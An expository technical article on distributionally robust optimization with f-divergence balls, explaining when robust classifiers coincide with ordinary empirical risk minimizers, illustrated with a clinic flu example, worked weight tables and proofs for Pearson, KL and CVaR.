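# When f-divergence robust classifiers coincide with the empirical risk minimizer

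## Ordinary training, distribution shift and the divergence ball

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a machine-learning model for conditions that differ from those in its training data. Ordinary training picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. DRO starts from a set of distributions close to the data and picks the model with the lowest worst-case loss over that set. The resulting model should be slightly less accurate on the original data but somewhat better protected when the data change.

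A popular version of the method often gives classifiers no such protection. Hu, Niu and colleagues proved that when the set is an f-divergence ball (defined below), robust training tends to return the same decisions as ordinary training. For the plain error rate the match is close to exact, because a classifier with lower ordinary error also has lower worst-case error. They posted the result in 2016 and published the final version at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2018 as *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* The abstract attributes the result to the particular losses used in classification and the wide variety of distributions in the set.

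### Classifiers and losses

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to each input. Suppose a clinic records only whether a patient has a fever and wants to predict whether the patient has flu. 30% of its patients have a fever, and flu is present in 70% of those patients and 10% of the others. With one yes-or-no input, the four possible rules are to predict flu for everyone, for no one, only for patients with a fever, or only for patients without a fever.

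The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. The rule that predicts flu only for patients with a fever is wrong about 30% of feverish patients and 10% of the others. Feverish patients make up 30% of the total, so the error rate is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 16%. No rule does better on these patients, because this one predicts the more probable label at each input. Such a rule is called the Bayes classifier for the distribution.

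Training selects a rule from a set called the model class. A model is well-specified if its class contains the Bayes classifier, or the true conditional distribution of labels. A class with all four of the clinic's rules is well-specified. If the clinic could choose only between "flu for everybody" and "flu for nobody", its model would be misspecified, and the better rule, "flu for nobody", would err on 28% of patients. The class of all measurable functions (roughly, every possible rule) is well-specified for any data distribution.

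Training software rarely minimises the 0-1 loss, which jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, so it gives an optimiser no direction to move in. Practitioners instead minimise a surrogate loss, which is continuous and often convex. A typical classifier computes a score $s$ and predicts flu when $s$ is positive. With $y = +1$ for flu and $y = -1$ for no flu, the logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-ys})$. For a patient who has flu, this loss is 0.13 at a score of 2, 2.13 at a score of −2 and 6.00 at a score of −6. The 0-1 loss is 1 at both negative scores. Hu and colleagues point out that earlier work on robust training with f-divergences had assumed the same loss in training and testing, which doesn't hold for classifiers trained on a surrogate loss and tested on the 0-1 loss.

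Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the parameters $\theta$ of a model $g_\theta$ that minimise the average loss on $N$ training examples:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \ell(g_\theta(x_i), y_i).$$

For the clinic, this means trying each rule on past records and keeping the one that makes the fewest mistakes, which is sensible if future patients resemble past ones.

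### Covariate shift and joint shift

Suppose a neighbouring practice starts referring its feverish patients to the clinic, raising the share of patients with a fever from 30% to 60%. Flu is still present in 70% of feverish patients and 10% of the others. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes while the label probabilities at each input stay fixed. The clinic's rule now misclassifies 22% of patients, but no rule using the same inputs would do better, since it still predicts the more likely label at each input.

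Suppose instead that another virus arrives that also causes fever, so only 40% of feverish patients have flu. This is a joint shift, a change in the distribution of inputs and labels together. Covariate shift is the special case in which the label probabilities given the input stay the same. The clinic's rule now misclassifies 25% of patients, while predicting flu for nobody misclassifies only 19%. The Bayes classifier has changed, so a clinic that had foreseen the virus would have wanted a different rule.

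### The ball, and the worst case as a reweighting

To be robust against shifts nobody has seen yet, one needs a measure of how far a new distribution $q$ lies from the training distribution $p$. An f-divergence is one:

$$D_f(q\|p) = \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)\right],$$

where $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$, so that the divergence is zero when $q = p$. Taking $f(t) = t\log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and $f(t) = (t-1)^2$ gives the Pearson chi-square divergence. The f-divergence ball of radius $\delta$ is the set of all $q$ with $D_f(q\|p) \le \delta$.

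The new referrals double the weight of feverish patients and multiply that of the others by 4/7, which gives a Pearson divergence of 0.3 × 1² + 0.7 × (3/7)² ≈ 0.43. The new virus doubles the weight of feverish patients without flu, multiplies that of feverish patients with flu by 4/7, and leaves the other weights unchanged, which gives a divergence of about 0.13. A Pearson ball of radius 0.5, the radius that Hu and colleagues use in their experiments, contains both shifts, and the new virus overturns the clinic's rule even though its divergence is much smaller.

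Robust training solves $\min_\theta \max_q \mathbb{E}_q[\ell]$ with $q$ ranging over the ball. Write $r = q/p$ for the ratio by which $q$ scales each example up or down. Then $\mathbb{E}_q[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_p[r\,\ell]$, and the inner problem becomes

$$\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}_p[r\,\ell] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_p[f(r)] \le \delta,\quad \mathbb{E}_p[r]=1,\quad r \ge 0.$$

This is usually described as a game. An adversary sees the classifier's losses and picks the weights $r$ that make the average loss as high as possible within a budget $\delta$, and the learner picks the classifier that does best against such weights. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) explains that the worst-case value is an upper bound on the classifier's loss under every distribution in the ball, and that the robust solution minimizes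 this bound. The bound applies only to the loss used in the problem, so a bound on the logistic loss is not an equally good bound on the error rate.

Radii from different papers are not always comparable, because papers can scale $f$ differently. Duchi and Namkoong, for example, put a factor of ½ in front of the chi-square divergence, so their radius of 0.25 is a radius of 0.5 here. Adding a multiple of $t-1$ to $f$ does not change the divergence, because the weights average 1, so $t\log t$ and $t \log t - t + 1$ define the same ball.

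A third set of weights has a cap but no budget. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) writes it in dual form as the largest value of $\mathbb{E}_p[r\,\ell]$ over weights that average 1 and lie between 0 and $1/\alpha$. The two definitions agree because an adversary does best by putting the maximum weight $1/\alpha$ on the highest losses, which uses up the total weight after a fraction $\alpha$ of the data. CVaR is also an f-divergence problem, with $f$ equal to zero up to $1/\alpha$ and infinite beyond. Duchi and Namkoong interpret the weights as subpopulations, so CVaR is the expected loss on the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the training distribution.

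### Ten examples by hand

For example, a classifier might have logistic losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 on ten training examples. The mean is $\bar\ell = 0.5$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma = 0.4$. A logistic loss above $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ means a wrong prediction, so the classifier gets the last four wrong.

With the Pearson divergence the adversary's problem takes two lines. The weights average 1, so

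$$\frac1N\sum_i r_i\ell_i = \bar\ell + \frac1N\sum_i (r_i-1)(\ell_i-\bar\ell) \le \bar\ell + \sqrt{\delta}\,\sigma.$$

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz together with the budget. It becomes an equality when $r_i - 1$ is proportional to $\ell_i - \bar\ell$, which gives

$$r_i = 1 + \sqrt{\delta}\,\frac{\ell_i - \bar\ell}{\sigma}.$$

At $\delta = 0.25$ this is $r_i = 1 + 1.25(\ell_i - 0.5)$, and the worst-case loss is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. For KL the weights are proportional to $\exp(\ell_i/\gamma)$, where the temperature $\gamma$ is set, in practice by binary search, so that the divergence equals the radius; $\gamma = 0.8$ corresponds to a radius of about 0.145. For CVaR one sorts the losses and assigns the maximum weight to each example, starting from the highest loss, until the total weight is used up. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) gives this procedure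 for finite samples. At $\alpha = 0.25$ the maximum weight is 4, so the two hardest examples get 4 each and the next gets the remaining 2.

| Loss | Examples | Pearson, δ = 0.25 | Pearson, δ = 1 | KL, δ ≈ 0.145 | CVaR, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.12 | 0 |
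| 0.8 | 1 | 1.38 | 1.75 | 1.27 | 2 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1.63 | 2.25 | 1.63 | 4 |
| 1.3 | 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.37 | 4 |
| **Worst-case loss** | | **0.70** | **0.90** | **0.73** | **1.08** |

In every column the weight moves towards the high losses. Past $\delta = 1$ the Pearson formula would give the two easiest examples negative weights, so the constraint $r \ge 0$ binds and the adversary gives them zero weight. At $\delta = 9$ the adversary can put weight 10 on the hardest example, and the worst-case loss stops rising at 1.3.

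All this holds for one fixed classifier. Training alternates between computing the worst-case weights for the current losses and taking a gradient step on the weighted loss. The weights depend only on the losses, not on which examples belong together or which shifts are likely in a clinic.

### What the adversary cannot do

A KL or Pearson ball contains only reweighted versions of the training distribution. If no patient in the training distribution had a rash, no distribution in the ball contains a patient with a rash, however large the radius. This is because $f$ grows faster than linearly for both divergences, and according to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), such a divergence is infinite for any $q$ that puts probability where $p$ has none. When $f$ grows only linearly, as in total variation, the ball could include new examples, but researchers often exclude them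 by definition.

In a finite sample the restriction is tighter, because the adversary can only reweight the $N$ observed points. If each patient's record is unique and carries one diagnosis, the adversary cannot attach a different diagnosis to any of them. Balls based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another, do contain distributions that put probability on new points, and they give different results.

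### A shrinking radius and a fixed one

Researchers use the same ball for two quite different jobs, and the radius shows which one they have in mind.

One job is to guard against sampling noise. The future looks just like the past, but the $n$ examples at hand are an imperfect picture of it. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, use a ball of radius $\rho/n$ around the sample for this. They take the lowest worst-case loss that any model achieves over the ball, and the lowest best-case loss, and show that these two numbers are the ends of a confidence interval for the best loss achievable on the true distribution. With $\rho = 3.84$, the 95% point of a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, the interval's coverage tends to exactly 95% as $n$ grows (under regularity conditions, including a unique best model). They also show that the worst-case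 loss is approximately

$$\bar\ell + \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{n}\operatorname{Var}(\ell)}.$$

For losses with a standard deviation of 0.4 and 10,000 examples, the added margin is about 0.008.

The ball can also be built to cover the whole unknown distribution rather than a single number. For $m$ possible outcomes, *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) gives the radius as $\frac{f''(1)}{2n}$ times a chi-square quantile with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. The clinic has four outcomes (fever or not, flu or not), so with 1,000 past patients the 95% Pearson radius is 7.81/1000 ≈ 0.008. The new virus produced a divergence of 0.13, about sixteen times that radius, so a ball sized only for sampling noise does not cover it.

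The ball can also guard against real changes in the distribution, but then its radius has to stay fixed as the sample grows, because more data about last year's patients doesn't help predict whether a new virus is coming. Duchi and Namkoong fix the radius, which can slow convergence. If $f(t)$ grows like $t^k$, their robust estimator approaches the best worst-case loss at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ for $k \ge 2$ (up to logarithmic factors), but at only $n^{-1/3}$ for $k = 1.5$, where the ball is larger. They call the choice of radius an open question in general and suggest tuning it on held-out groups, such as groups made by sorting the data by label.

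Even outside classification, robust training with a fixed radius can give the same answer as ordinary training. Duchi and Namkoong give the example of linear regression where the true relationship is linear and the noise is symmetric with a single peak. For every threshold, the true line's loss is at least as likely as any other line's to fall below that threshold. The true line therefore has the lowest average loss under any reweighting that favours high losses, so with the whole distribution available, robust and ordinary training can produce the same line whatever the ball.

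The theorems of Hu and colleagues hold for every finite $\delta > 0$, but they matter most when the radius is fixed, say at $\delta = 0.5$, because the goal is then a classifier that performs well under distribution shift. A confidence interval built from a shrinking ball needs only the value of the worst-case loss, which stays informative even if the empirical risk minimizer attains it.

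## Why worst-case error depends only on ordinary error

A classifier's ordinary error is its average 0-1 loss on the training distribution, and its worst-case error is its average 0-1 loss on the least favourable distribution in the ball. The first theorem of Hu and colleagues is that the two errors rank classifiers in the same order, except for ties where the worst-case error is 100%. Write $R(\theta)$ for the ordinary error of the classifier with parameters $\theta$ and $R_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$ for its worst-case error. For any two classifiers $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$:

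1. If $R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1) < 1$, then $R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1) < R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$ if and only if $R(\theta_1) < R(\theta_2)$.
2. If $R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1) = 1$ and $R(\theta_1) \le R(\theta_2)$, then $R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2) = 1$.

The same holds on a finite sample, where $R$ is the error rate on the $N$ training examples and $R_{\text{adv}}$ is the error rate under the worst reweighting of them.

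The clinic's four rules show both parts at work. The worst-case errors below are for a Pearson ball of radius 0.5.

| Rule | Ordinary error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| Flu only for patients with a fever | 16% | 42% |
| Flu for nobody | 28% | 60% |
| Flu for everybody | 72% | 100% |
| Flu only for patients without a fever | 84% | 100% |

The last two rules have the same worst-case error although one of them is clearly worse, which is why the theorem needs its second part. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) restates the theorem as an equivalence for any two predictors without this exception, which makes its version slightly too strong.

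The theorem doesn't make the first rule the best one on every distribution in the ball, because each rule has its own worst distribution. The worst one for the fever rule puts weight 2.62 on the patients it gets wrong (feverish without flu, or flu without fever) and 0.69 on everyone else. On that distribution, the fever rule errs on 42% of patients and "flu for nobody" errs on 33%. But "flu for nobody" errs on 60% on its own worst distribution. Robust training picks the fever rule, as ordinary training does, because its worst-case error is lower.

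### The proof

Fix a classifier that gets a fraction $e$ of the training distribution wrong. Its loss is 1 on those examples and 0 on the rest, so the quantity the adversary maximises, $\mathbb{E}_p[r\,\ell]$, is the total weight on the wrong examples. How that weight is spread among them affects how much of the divergence budget the adversary uses, but not the error. Since $f$ is convex, the average of $f(r)$ over a group of examples is at least $f$ of the group's average weight (Jensen's inequality). So we can replace every weight on a wrong example by the average weight of the wrong examples, and do the same for the correct ones. The error stays the same, the weights still average 1, and the divergence cannot increase.

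For the ten examples from earlier, the Pearson weights for the logistic loss at $\delta = 0.25$ give an error rate of 62.5%. Averaging the weights within the wrong and correct groups gives 1.56 on each of the four wrong examples and 0.63 on each of the six correct ones. This leaves the error rate at 62.5% but lowers the divergence from 0.25 to 0.21. An adversary that maximizes the error rate can use the remaining 0.04 to put more weight on the wrong examples, which raises the error rate to 64.5%.

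**Reducing the problem to one number.** Two weights remain, $r_1$ on the wrong examples and $r_0$ on the correct ones, with $e\,r_1 + (1-e)\,r_0 = 1$. Let $q = e\,r_1$ be the error rate after reweighting. Then $r_1 = q/e$ and $r_0 = (1-q)/(1-e)$, and the budget becomes

$$e\,f\!\left(\frac{q}{e}\right) + (1-e)\,f\!\left(\frac{1-q}{1-e}\right) \le \delta.$$

The left side is the f-divergence between two biased coins, one that lands on "wrong" with probability $q$ and one that does so with probability $e$. The worst-case error is therefore

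$$W(e) = \max\{q \le 1 : D_f(\text{Bernoulli}(q)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(e)) \le \delta\}.$$

This formula depends on the classifier only through its ordinary error $e$, so two classifiers with the same ordinary error have the same worst-case error, even if they make their mistakes on completely different patients.

Duchi and Namkoong, who use $W$ to study how hard a worst-case loss is to estimate, note that it is nondecreasing and concave in $e$. Concavity follows because the divergence between two coins is jointly convex in $q$ and $e$. So if $q_a$ is within budget for error $e_a$, and $q_b$ for $e_b$, then any mixture of $q_a$ and $q_b$ is within budget for the same mixture of $e_a$ and $e_b$.

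Concavity is nearly all one needs. A classifier that is always wrong has $W(1) = 1$. Now take errors $e < e'$ with $W(e) < 1$, and write $e'$ as a mixture of $e$ and 1, that is $e' = t\,e + (1-t)$ with $t = (1-e')/(1-e) < 1$. Then

$$W(e') \ge t\,W(e) + (1-t) > W(e).$$

So $W$ increases strictly until it reaches 1 and then stays there, because it is nondecreasing. The strict increase proves the first part of the theorem, and the plateau proves the second. The same argument works on a finite sample, with averages in place of expectations and $e$ a multiple of $1/N$.

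Hu and colleagues give a longer but perhaps more intuitive proof of the strict increase. They show that the adversary always needs strictly less than the full budget $\delta$ to raise the worse classifier's error to the better classifier's worst-case error, so it can use the remainder to raise the error further. For example, with the Pearson divergence and $\delta = 0.5$, a classifier with 10% ordinary error has a worst-case error of 31.2%. Raising the error of a classifier with 20% ordinary error to 31.2% uses only 0.08 of the budget.

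### Closed forms

For the Pearson chi-square divergence, the divergence between the two coins simplifies:

$$\frac{(q-e)^2}{e} + \frac{(q-e)^2}{1-e} = \frac{(q-e)^2}{e(1-e)}.$$

Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

$$W(e) = e + \sqrt{\delta\,e(1-e)} \quad\text{for } e \le \frac{1}{1+\delta},$$

and $W(e) = 1$ for larger errors. This is the earlier formula, mean plus $\sqrt\delta$ times the standard deviation, since a 0-1 loss with mean $e$ has variance $e(1-e)$. The formula holds only while no weight would have to turn negative, a condition that *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization* (2026) attaches to the general version too. With the 0-1 loss it is easy to check, because the weight on correct examples hits zero at exactly the point where the worst-case error hits 1. With a loss that takes many values, some weights can hit zero long before the worst-case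 loss stops rising, as they did for the ten examples at $\delta = 1$.

For the KL divergence, $W(e)$ is the larger solution $q$ of

$$q\log\frac{q}{e} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-e} = \delta.$$

This equation has no solution in elementary functions, but bisection solves it numerically in a few steps. At $q = 1$ the left side equals $\log(1/e)$, so the worst-case error reaches 1 at $e = \exp(-\delta)$.

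CVaR at level $\alpha$ is simpler still. The adversary can put weight at most $1/\alpha$ on each wrong example, so the error rate after reweighting is at most $e/\alpha$, and it can't exceed 1:

$$W(e) = \min\left(1, \frac{e}{\alpha}\right).$$

*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) derives this formula. Its Proposition 1 shows that if all the classifiers in a class are deterministic, any classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest CVaR of the 0-1 loss. If that lowest ordinary error is below $\alpha$, the two sets of minimisers are identical. CVaR needed its own proof because the argument of Hu and colleagues has the adversary use exactly its full budget, and CVaR has no budget. The concavity argument above covers both cases.

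| Ordinary error | Pearson, δ = 0.5 | KL, δ = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reaches 1 at** | **0.667** | **0.607** | **0.25** |

Every column increases down the table until it reaches 1. At 10% error, the Pearson adversary puts weight 3.12 on each wrong example and 0.76 on each correct one. These weights use the whole budget, since 0.1 × 2.12² + 0.9 × 0.24² ≈ 0.5. The KL adversary puts weight 4.95 on each wrong example and 0.56 on each correct one. The KL ball allows the larger weight because $t\log t$ grows more slowly than $(t-1)^2$, so very large weights use less of the budget.

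This difference becomes extreme when the ordinary error is small. To keep the worst-case error below 5% at $\delta = 0.5$, the ordinary error must be below 0.42% under the Pearson divergence and below about 0.9 in a million under KL. Statements like "robust to all shifts within radius 0.5" therefore mean little without the name of the divergence.

Operations researchers use the same calculation for chance constraints, which require that a bad event have at most some small probability. According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Jiang and Guan, among others, proved that requiring a chance constraint to hold for every distribution in an f-divergence ball is equivalent to imposing an ordinary chance constraint with an adjusted risk level. When the bad event is a misclassification and the limit on worst-case error is 5%, the adjusted risk levels are the ordinary errors of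 0.42% and 0.9 in a million.

### Saturation

The robust objective is flat above the ordinary error $e$ at which $W(e)$ reaches 1, because the adversary can then move all the probability onto the classifier's mistakes. Every classifier in this range has a worst-case error of 1, even though their ordinary errors differ.

Duchi and Namkoong give the saturation point for a whole family of divergences, in which $f(t)$ grows like $t^k$. With their radius $\rho$, the worst-case error is 1 as soon as the ordinary error is at least

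$$\bigl(1 + k(k-1)\rho\bigr)^{-1/(k-1)}.$$

For $k = 2$ this is $1/(1+2\rho)$, which agrees with $1/(1+\delta)$ because the radius $\rho$ is half the radius $\delta$ used here. As $k$ decreases to 1, it tends to $\exp(-\rho)$, the KL value.

Some divergences do not saturate, such as the one given by $f(t) = -\log t$, which is the KL divergence with its two arguments swapped. Moving all the probability onto the mistakes would give the correct examples weight zero and make the divergence infinite, since $-\log 0 = \infty$. The worst-case error therefore stays below 1 for every classifier that is ever right, so the first part of the theorem applies to all of them.

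A classifier with 10% ordinary error saturates only when the radius reaches $\delta = 9$ for the Pearson divergence or $\delta \approx 2.3$ for KL, so decent classifiers usually don't saturate at the radii researchers typically use. In a problem with two labels, one of the two constant rules ("flu for everybody" or "flu for nobody") always has an error of at most 50%. If the model class contains both, the whole class can saturate only when the saturation point is 50% or lower. That requires $\delta \ge 1$ for the Pearson divergence, $\delta \ge \log 2 \approx 0.69$ for KL, or $\alpha \le 0.5$ for CVaR.

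CVaR is most problematic at small $\alpha$. As Zhai and colleagues point out, a deterministic classifier that is right 90% of the time has a CVaR of 1 at $\alpha = 0.1$. A classifier that is right 60% of the time has the same CVaR. On a moderately hard task, nearly all models will therefore have an error of exactly 100% on their worst 10% of examples.

If every classifier in the class has saturated, they all solve the robust problem, and the robust objective gives no reason to prefer the ordinary minimiser. For the 0-1 loss, the two objectives have different sets of minimisers only in this case, and robust training does not help here.

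### What this means for choosing models

Below saturation, minimising worst-case 0-1 error is the same as minimising ordinary error. The theorem covers every use of the 0-1 loss after training, such as comparing finished models, tuning and reporting, but it does not cover training on a surrogate loss.

For instance, suppose a team trains three models with different regularisation strengths and gets validation errors of 16%, 17% and 18%. The Pearson worst-case errors at $\delta = 0.5$ are 41.9%, 43.6% and 45.2%. The team will pick the first model by either measure, and changing the radius or the divergence won't alter the choice unless the worst-case errors saturate at 100%. Hu and colleagues likewise conclude that selecting hyperparameters by worst-case 0-1 error amounts to selecting them by accuracy on the training distribution.

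They also left worst-case 0-1 error out of their experimental results because the ordinary error already determines it. On satimage, one of their datasets, a model from ordinary training had an error of 25.2%, and a model from robust training with the KL ball had an error of 30.8%. At their radius of 0.5, the formula gives worst-case errors of about 73% and 79%. The robustly trained model did worse even on worst-case error over its own ball, because the training used cross-entropy and this error uses the 0-1 loss.

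The theorem compares classifiers on the same sample. In cross-validation, averaging worst-case errors over folds can rank classifiers differently from their average ordinary error, because $W$ is concave. For example, with the Pearson divergence and $\delta = 0.5$, a model with errors of 10% and 20% on two folds has an average worst-case error of 39.7%, while a model with 15% on both folds has 40.2%, although their average ordinary error is the same. The averaged worst-case error is therefore slightly lower for models whose results vary between folds, which is undesirable in a measure of robustness. Pooling the predictions from all folds before computing the worst case removes the effect.

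An estimate of worst-case error is also noisier than the ordinary error behind it. For a classifier with a true error of 1% and a test set of 1,000 examples, the standard error of the measured error rate is about 0.3 percentage points. The slope of the Pearson $W$ at 1% is about 4.5, so the estimated worst-case error is about 8%, with a standard error of roughly 1.4 points. Duchi and Namkoong use this sensitivity to prove their lower bounds. They consider a loss that is zero except on a rare event and show that the event can have a large influence on the worst-case value, so estimating that value well requires enough data to observe the event.

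### What the proof uses

The argument relies on three premises, and it fails if any one of them goes.

The loss takes only two values. This is what allows a single number, $e$, to describe the whole distribution of the loss. Suppose the clinic decides that missing a case of flu costs 5 and a false alarm costs 1. The loss now takes the values 0, 1 and 5. The fever rule has an average cost of 0.09 × 1 + 0.07 × 5 = 0.44, against 0.72 for "flu for everybody", so ordinary training still chooses the fever rule. But the standard deviation of its cost is 1.28, and the worst-case average cost over the Pearson ball of radius 0.5 is 0.44 + 0.71 × 1.28 ≈ 1.35. "Flu for everybody" never misses a case, so its cost can't go above 1 on any distribution. Robust training therefore picks "flu for everybody", and the two methods disagree. Nothing about the ball or the model class has changed, only the loss.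 (A loss that takes the values 0 and 5 would have been fine, since it is the 0-1 loss in different units.)

The predictions are deterministic. A classifier that draws its prediction at random can have an expected loss anywhere between 0 and 1 on a single example, and Zhai and colleagues use this property.

The result depends on the adversary being able to give any two examples different weights. The averaging step gives one weight to all the examples a classifier gets wrong and another to all those it gets right, and the ball has to contain the resulting distribution for every classifier. It wouldn't if the adversary had to give the same weight to, say, all feverish patients, with or without flu. The worst-case error of the fever rule over the same Pearson radius would then be 22% instead of 42%, and two rules with the same ordinary error could have different worst-case errors. *Out of Distribution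 Generalization in Machine Learning* explains that if the probability of any example might go up, the best one can do is minimise the error across all examples equally, which ordinary training already does.

The proof needs few assumptions. The model class can be anything, from two constant rules to a deep network, and it need not be well-specified. The number of labels and label noise don't matter, and the function $f$ need not be smooth. The classifiers need not be trained well, or at all, because the proof compares any two of them by their error rates.

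## Surrogate losses with an unrestricted model

The theorem about the 0-1 loss doesn't cover training on a surrogate loss, where robust and ordinary training produce different scores. The second theorem of Hu and colleagues shows that these scores still lead to the same decisions if the model can represent any function and the surrogate is classification-calibrated.

### Classification calibration

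Let $\eta$ be the probability of the label $+1$ at some input, and let $\phi(ys)$ be the surrogate loss for a score $s$ and a label $y$. The average loss at that input is

$$C_\eta(s) = \eta\,\phi(s) + (1-\eta)\,\phi(-s).$$

With an unrestricted model, the score at each input can be set separately, so ordinary training minimises $C_\eta$ input by input. For the clinic's feverish patients, $\eta = 0.7$. With the logistic loss, $C_\eta$ is lowest at $s = \log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, the log-odds of flu, where it equals 0.61. Any score of zero or below gives an average loss of at least 0.69, so the best score has the right sign.

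*Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) turned this into a definition. A loss is classification-calibrated if, for every $\eta \ne 1/2$, the lowest average loss with a score of zero or the wrong sign is strictly higher than the lowest average loss overall. The definition excludes $\eta = 1/2$ because both predictions are equally good there.

A convex loss is calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at 0 with a negative slope there. The logistic loss, the exponential loss $e^{-ys}$ and the hinge loss $\max(0, 1-ys)$ all meet this condition. Bartlett and colleagues also give a loss that doesn't, equal to $e^{-2z}$ for $z \le 0$ and $e^{-z}$ for $z > 0$, where $z = ys$. It is strictly convex and decreasing, but it has a kink at 0. For any $\eta$ between 1/3 and 2/3 the best score is exactly 0, so a patient with a 40% chance of flu gets the same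 score as one with a 60% chance.

They prove that a surrogate loss is calibrated if and only if every sequence of models whose average surrogate loss approaches its minimum also approaches the Bayes error rate. As *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) points out, this equivalence holds for the class of all measurable functions and isn't relevant to a smaller model class.

With three or more labels, the model gives each label a score and predicts the label with the highest one. *On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods* (Tewari and Bartlett, 2007) extends calibration to this case and finds that several natural losses are not calibrated. One is Crammer and Singer's, which is the largest hinge penalty over the wrong labels. Suppose the three labels have probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. Equal scores give a loss of 1. Raising the first label's score by a small $t$ increases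 the average loss to $1 - 0.4t + 0.6t$. Equal scores are optimal, so the model doesn't identify the most likely label. The loss is still not calibrated if a smooth function replaces the hinge. The softmax cross-entropy, which most neural-network classifiers use, is calibrated.

### What the second theorem states

The theorem has three conditions:

1. The function $f$ that defines the divergence is differentiable.
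2. The model class contains all measurable functions, and training uses the true distribution $p$ rather than a sample.
3. The loss is classification-calibrated. With two labels it must also be margin-based, meaning that it depends only on $ys$. With more labels it must be symmetric in the classes, meaning that renaming the classes and reordering the scores to match leaves it unchanged.

Let $g$ be any solution of the robust problem, and let $q^*$ be the distribution in the ball on which $g$ has its highest loss. By the theorem, $g$ predicts the same label as the Bayes classifier almost surely under $q^*$, meaning except on a set of inputs with probability zero under $q^*$. The theorem also states that at least one robust solution agrees with the Bayes classifier almost surely under $p$.

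The Bayes classifier here is the one for the training distribution $p$. Since $g$ minimises the loss on $q^*$, it predicts the likelier label under $q^*$. The nontrivial part of the theorem is that this label is also the likelier one under $p$.

### Why the adversary never flips a label

Hu and colleagues argue by contradiction. Suppose the robust rule predicts "no flu" for feverish patients, although 70% of them have flu. Because the rule minimises the loss on $q^*$, the model is unrestricted and the loss is calibrated, "no flu" must be the more likely label for them under $q^*$. Say that 55% of them have no flu under $q^*$. To raise this share from 30% to 55%, the adversary must put weight 1.83 on feverish patients without flu and 0.64 on those with it.

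But the rule predicts "no flu", so its loss is lower on the patients without flu, and the adversary has put the larger weight on them. Suppose the adversary moves one percentage point of the feverish group back from "no flu" to "flu". The two weights become 1.80 and 0.66, which are closer together, and the Pearson divergence within the group falls from 0.30 to 0.27. The new distribution is therefore still in the ball and has a higher average loss, so $q^*$ was not the worst case.

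The adversary can push the label probabilities at each input towards 50%, but it never gains by pushing them past 50%.

An unrestricted model can fit the more likely label at one input without changing its scores elsewhere. Calibration links the sign of the score to the more likely label, and the symmetry of the loss guarantees that the predicted label has the lower loss. Hu and colleagues use the differentiability of $f$ to show that the divergence doesn't rise, but convexity is enough for that step, as in the proof for the 0-1 loss. The argument therefore also covers CVaR, whose $f$ isn't differentiable.

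### Inputs with no weight

The theorem's first statement applies only to inputs that have positive probability under $q^*$. With the Pearson divergence, the adversary may give some inputs zero weight, and the robust problem then barely constrains the scores at those inputs.

A made-up example, not from the paper, shows how much this can matter. Half of a hospital's patients have symptom A and disease 1. The other half have symptom B, and of these 40% have disease 1, 30% disease 2 and 30% disease 3. The hospital trains a robust model with cross-entropy and a Pearson ball of radius 1.03. The model gives B patients probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 for diseases 1, 2 and 3. The worst-case weights are 1.7 on B patients with disease 1, 2.2 on other B patients and 0 on A patients, who get no weight unless their loss exceeds about 0.98.

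A model that gives A patients a probability of 0.4 for disease 1 and 0.6 for disease 2 has a loss of 0.92 on each of them. This model is optimal for the robust problem, but it misdiagnoses half of the hospital's patients. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because there are no A patients under $q^*$, and another robust solution diagnoses them correctly.

With two labels and the logistic loss, the problem nearly disappears. A score of zero everywhere has a loss of 0.69 on every example, so the robust optimum is at most 0.69. An example gets no weight when its loss is below a threshold, and this threshold can't be higher than the optimum. So if an input gets no weight, every label that occurs with it has a loss of at most 0.69, which means the score is zero or has the right sign.

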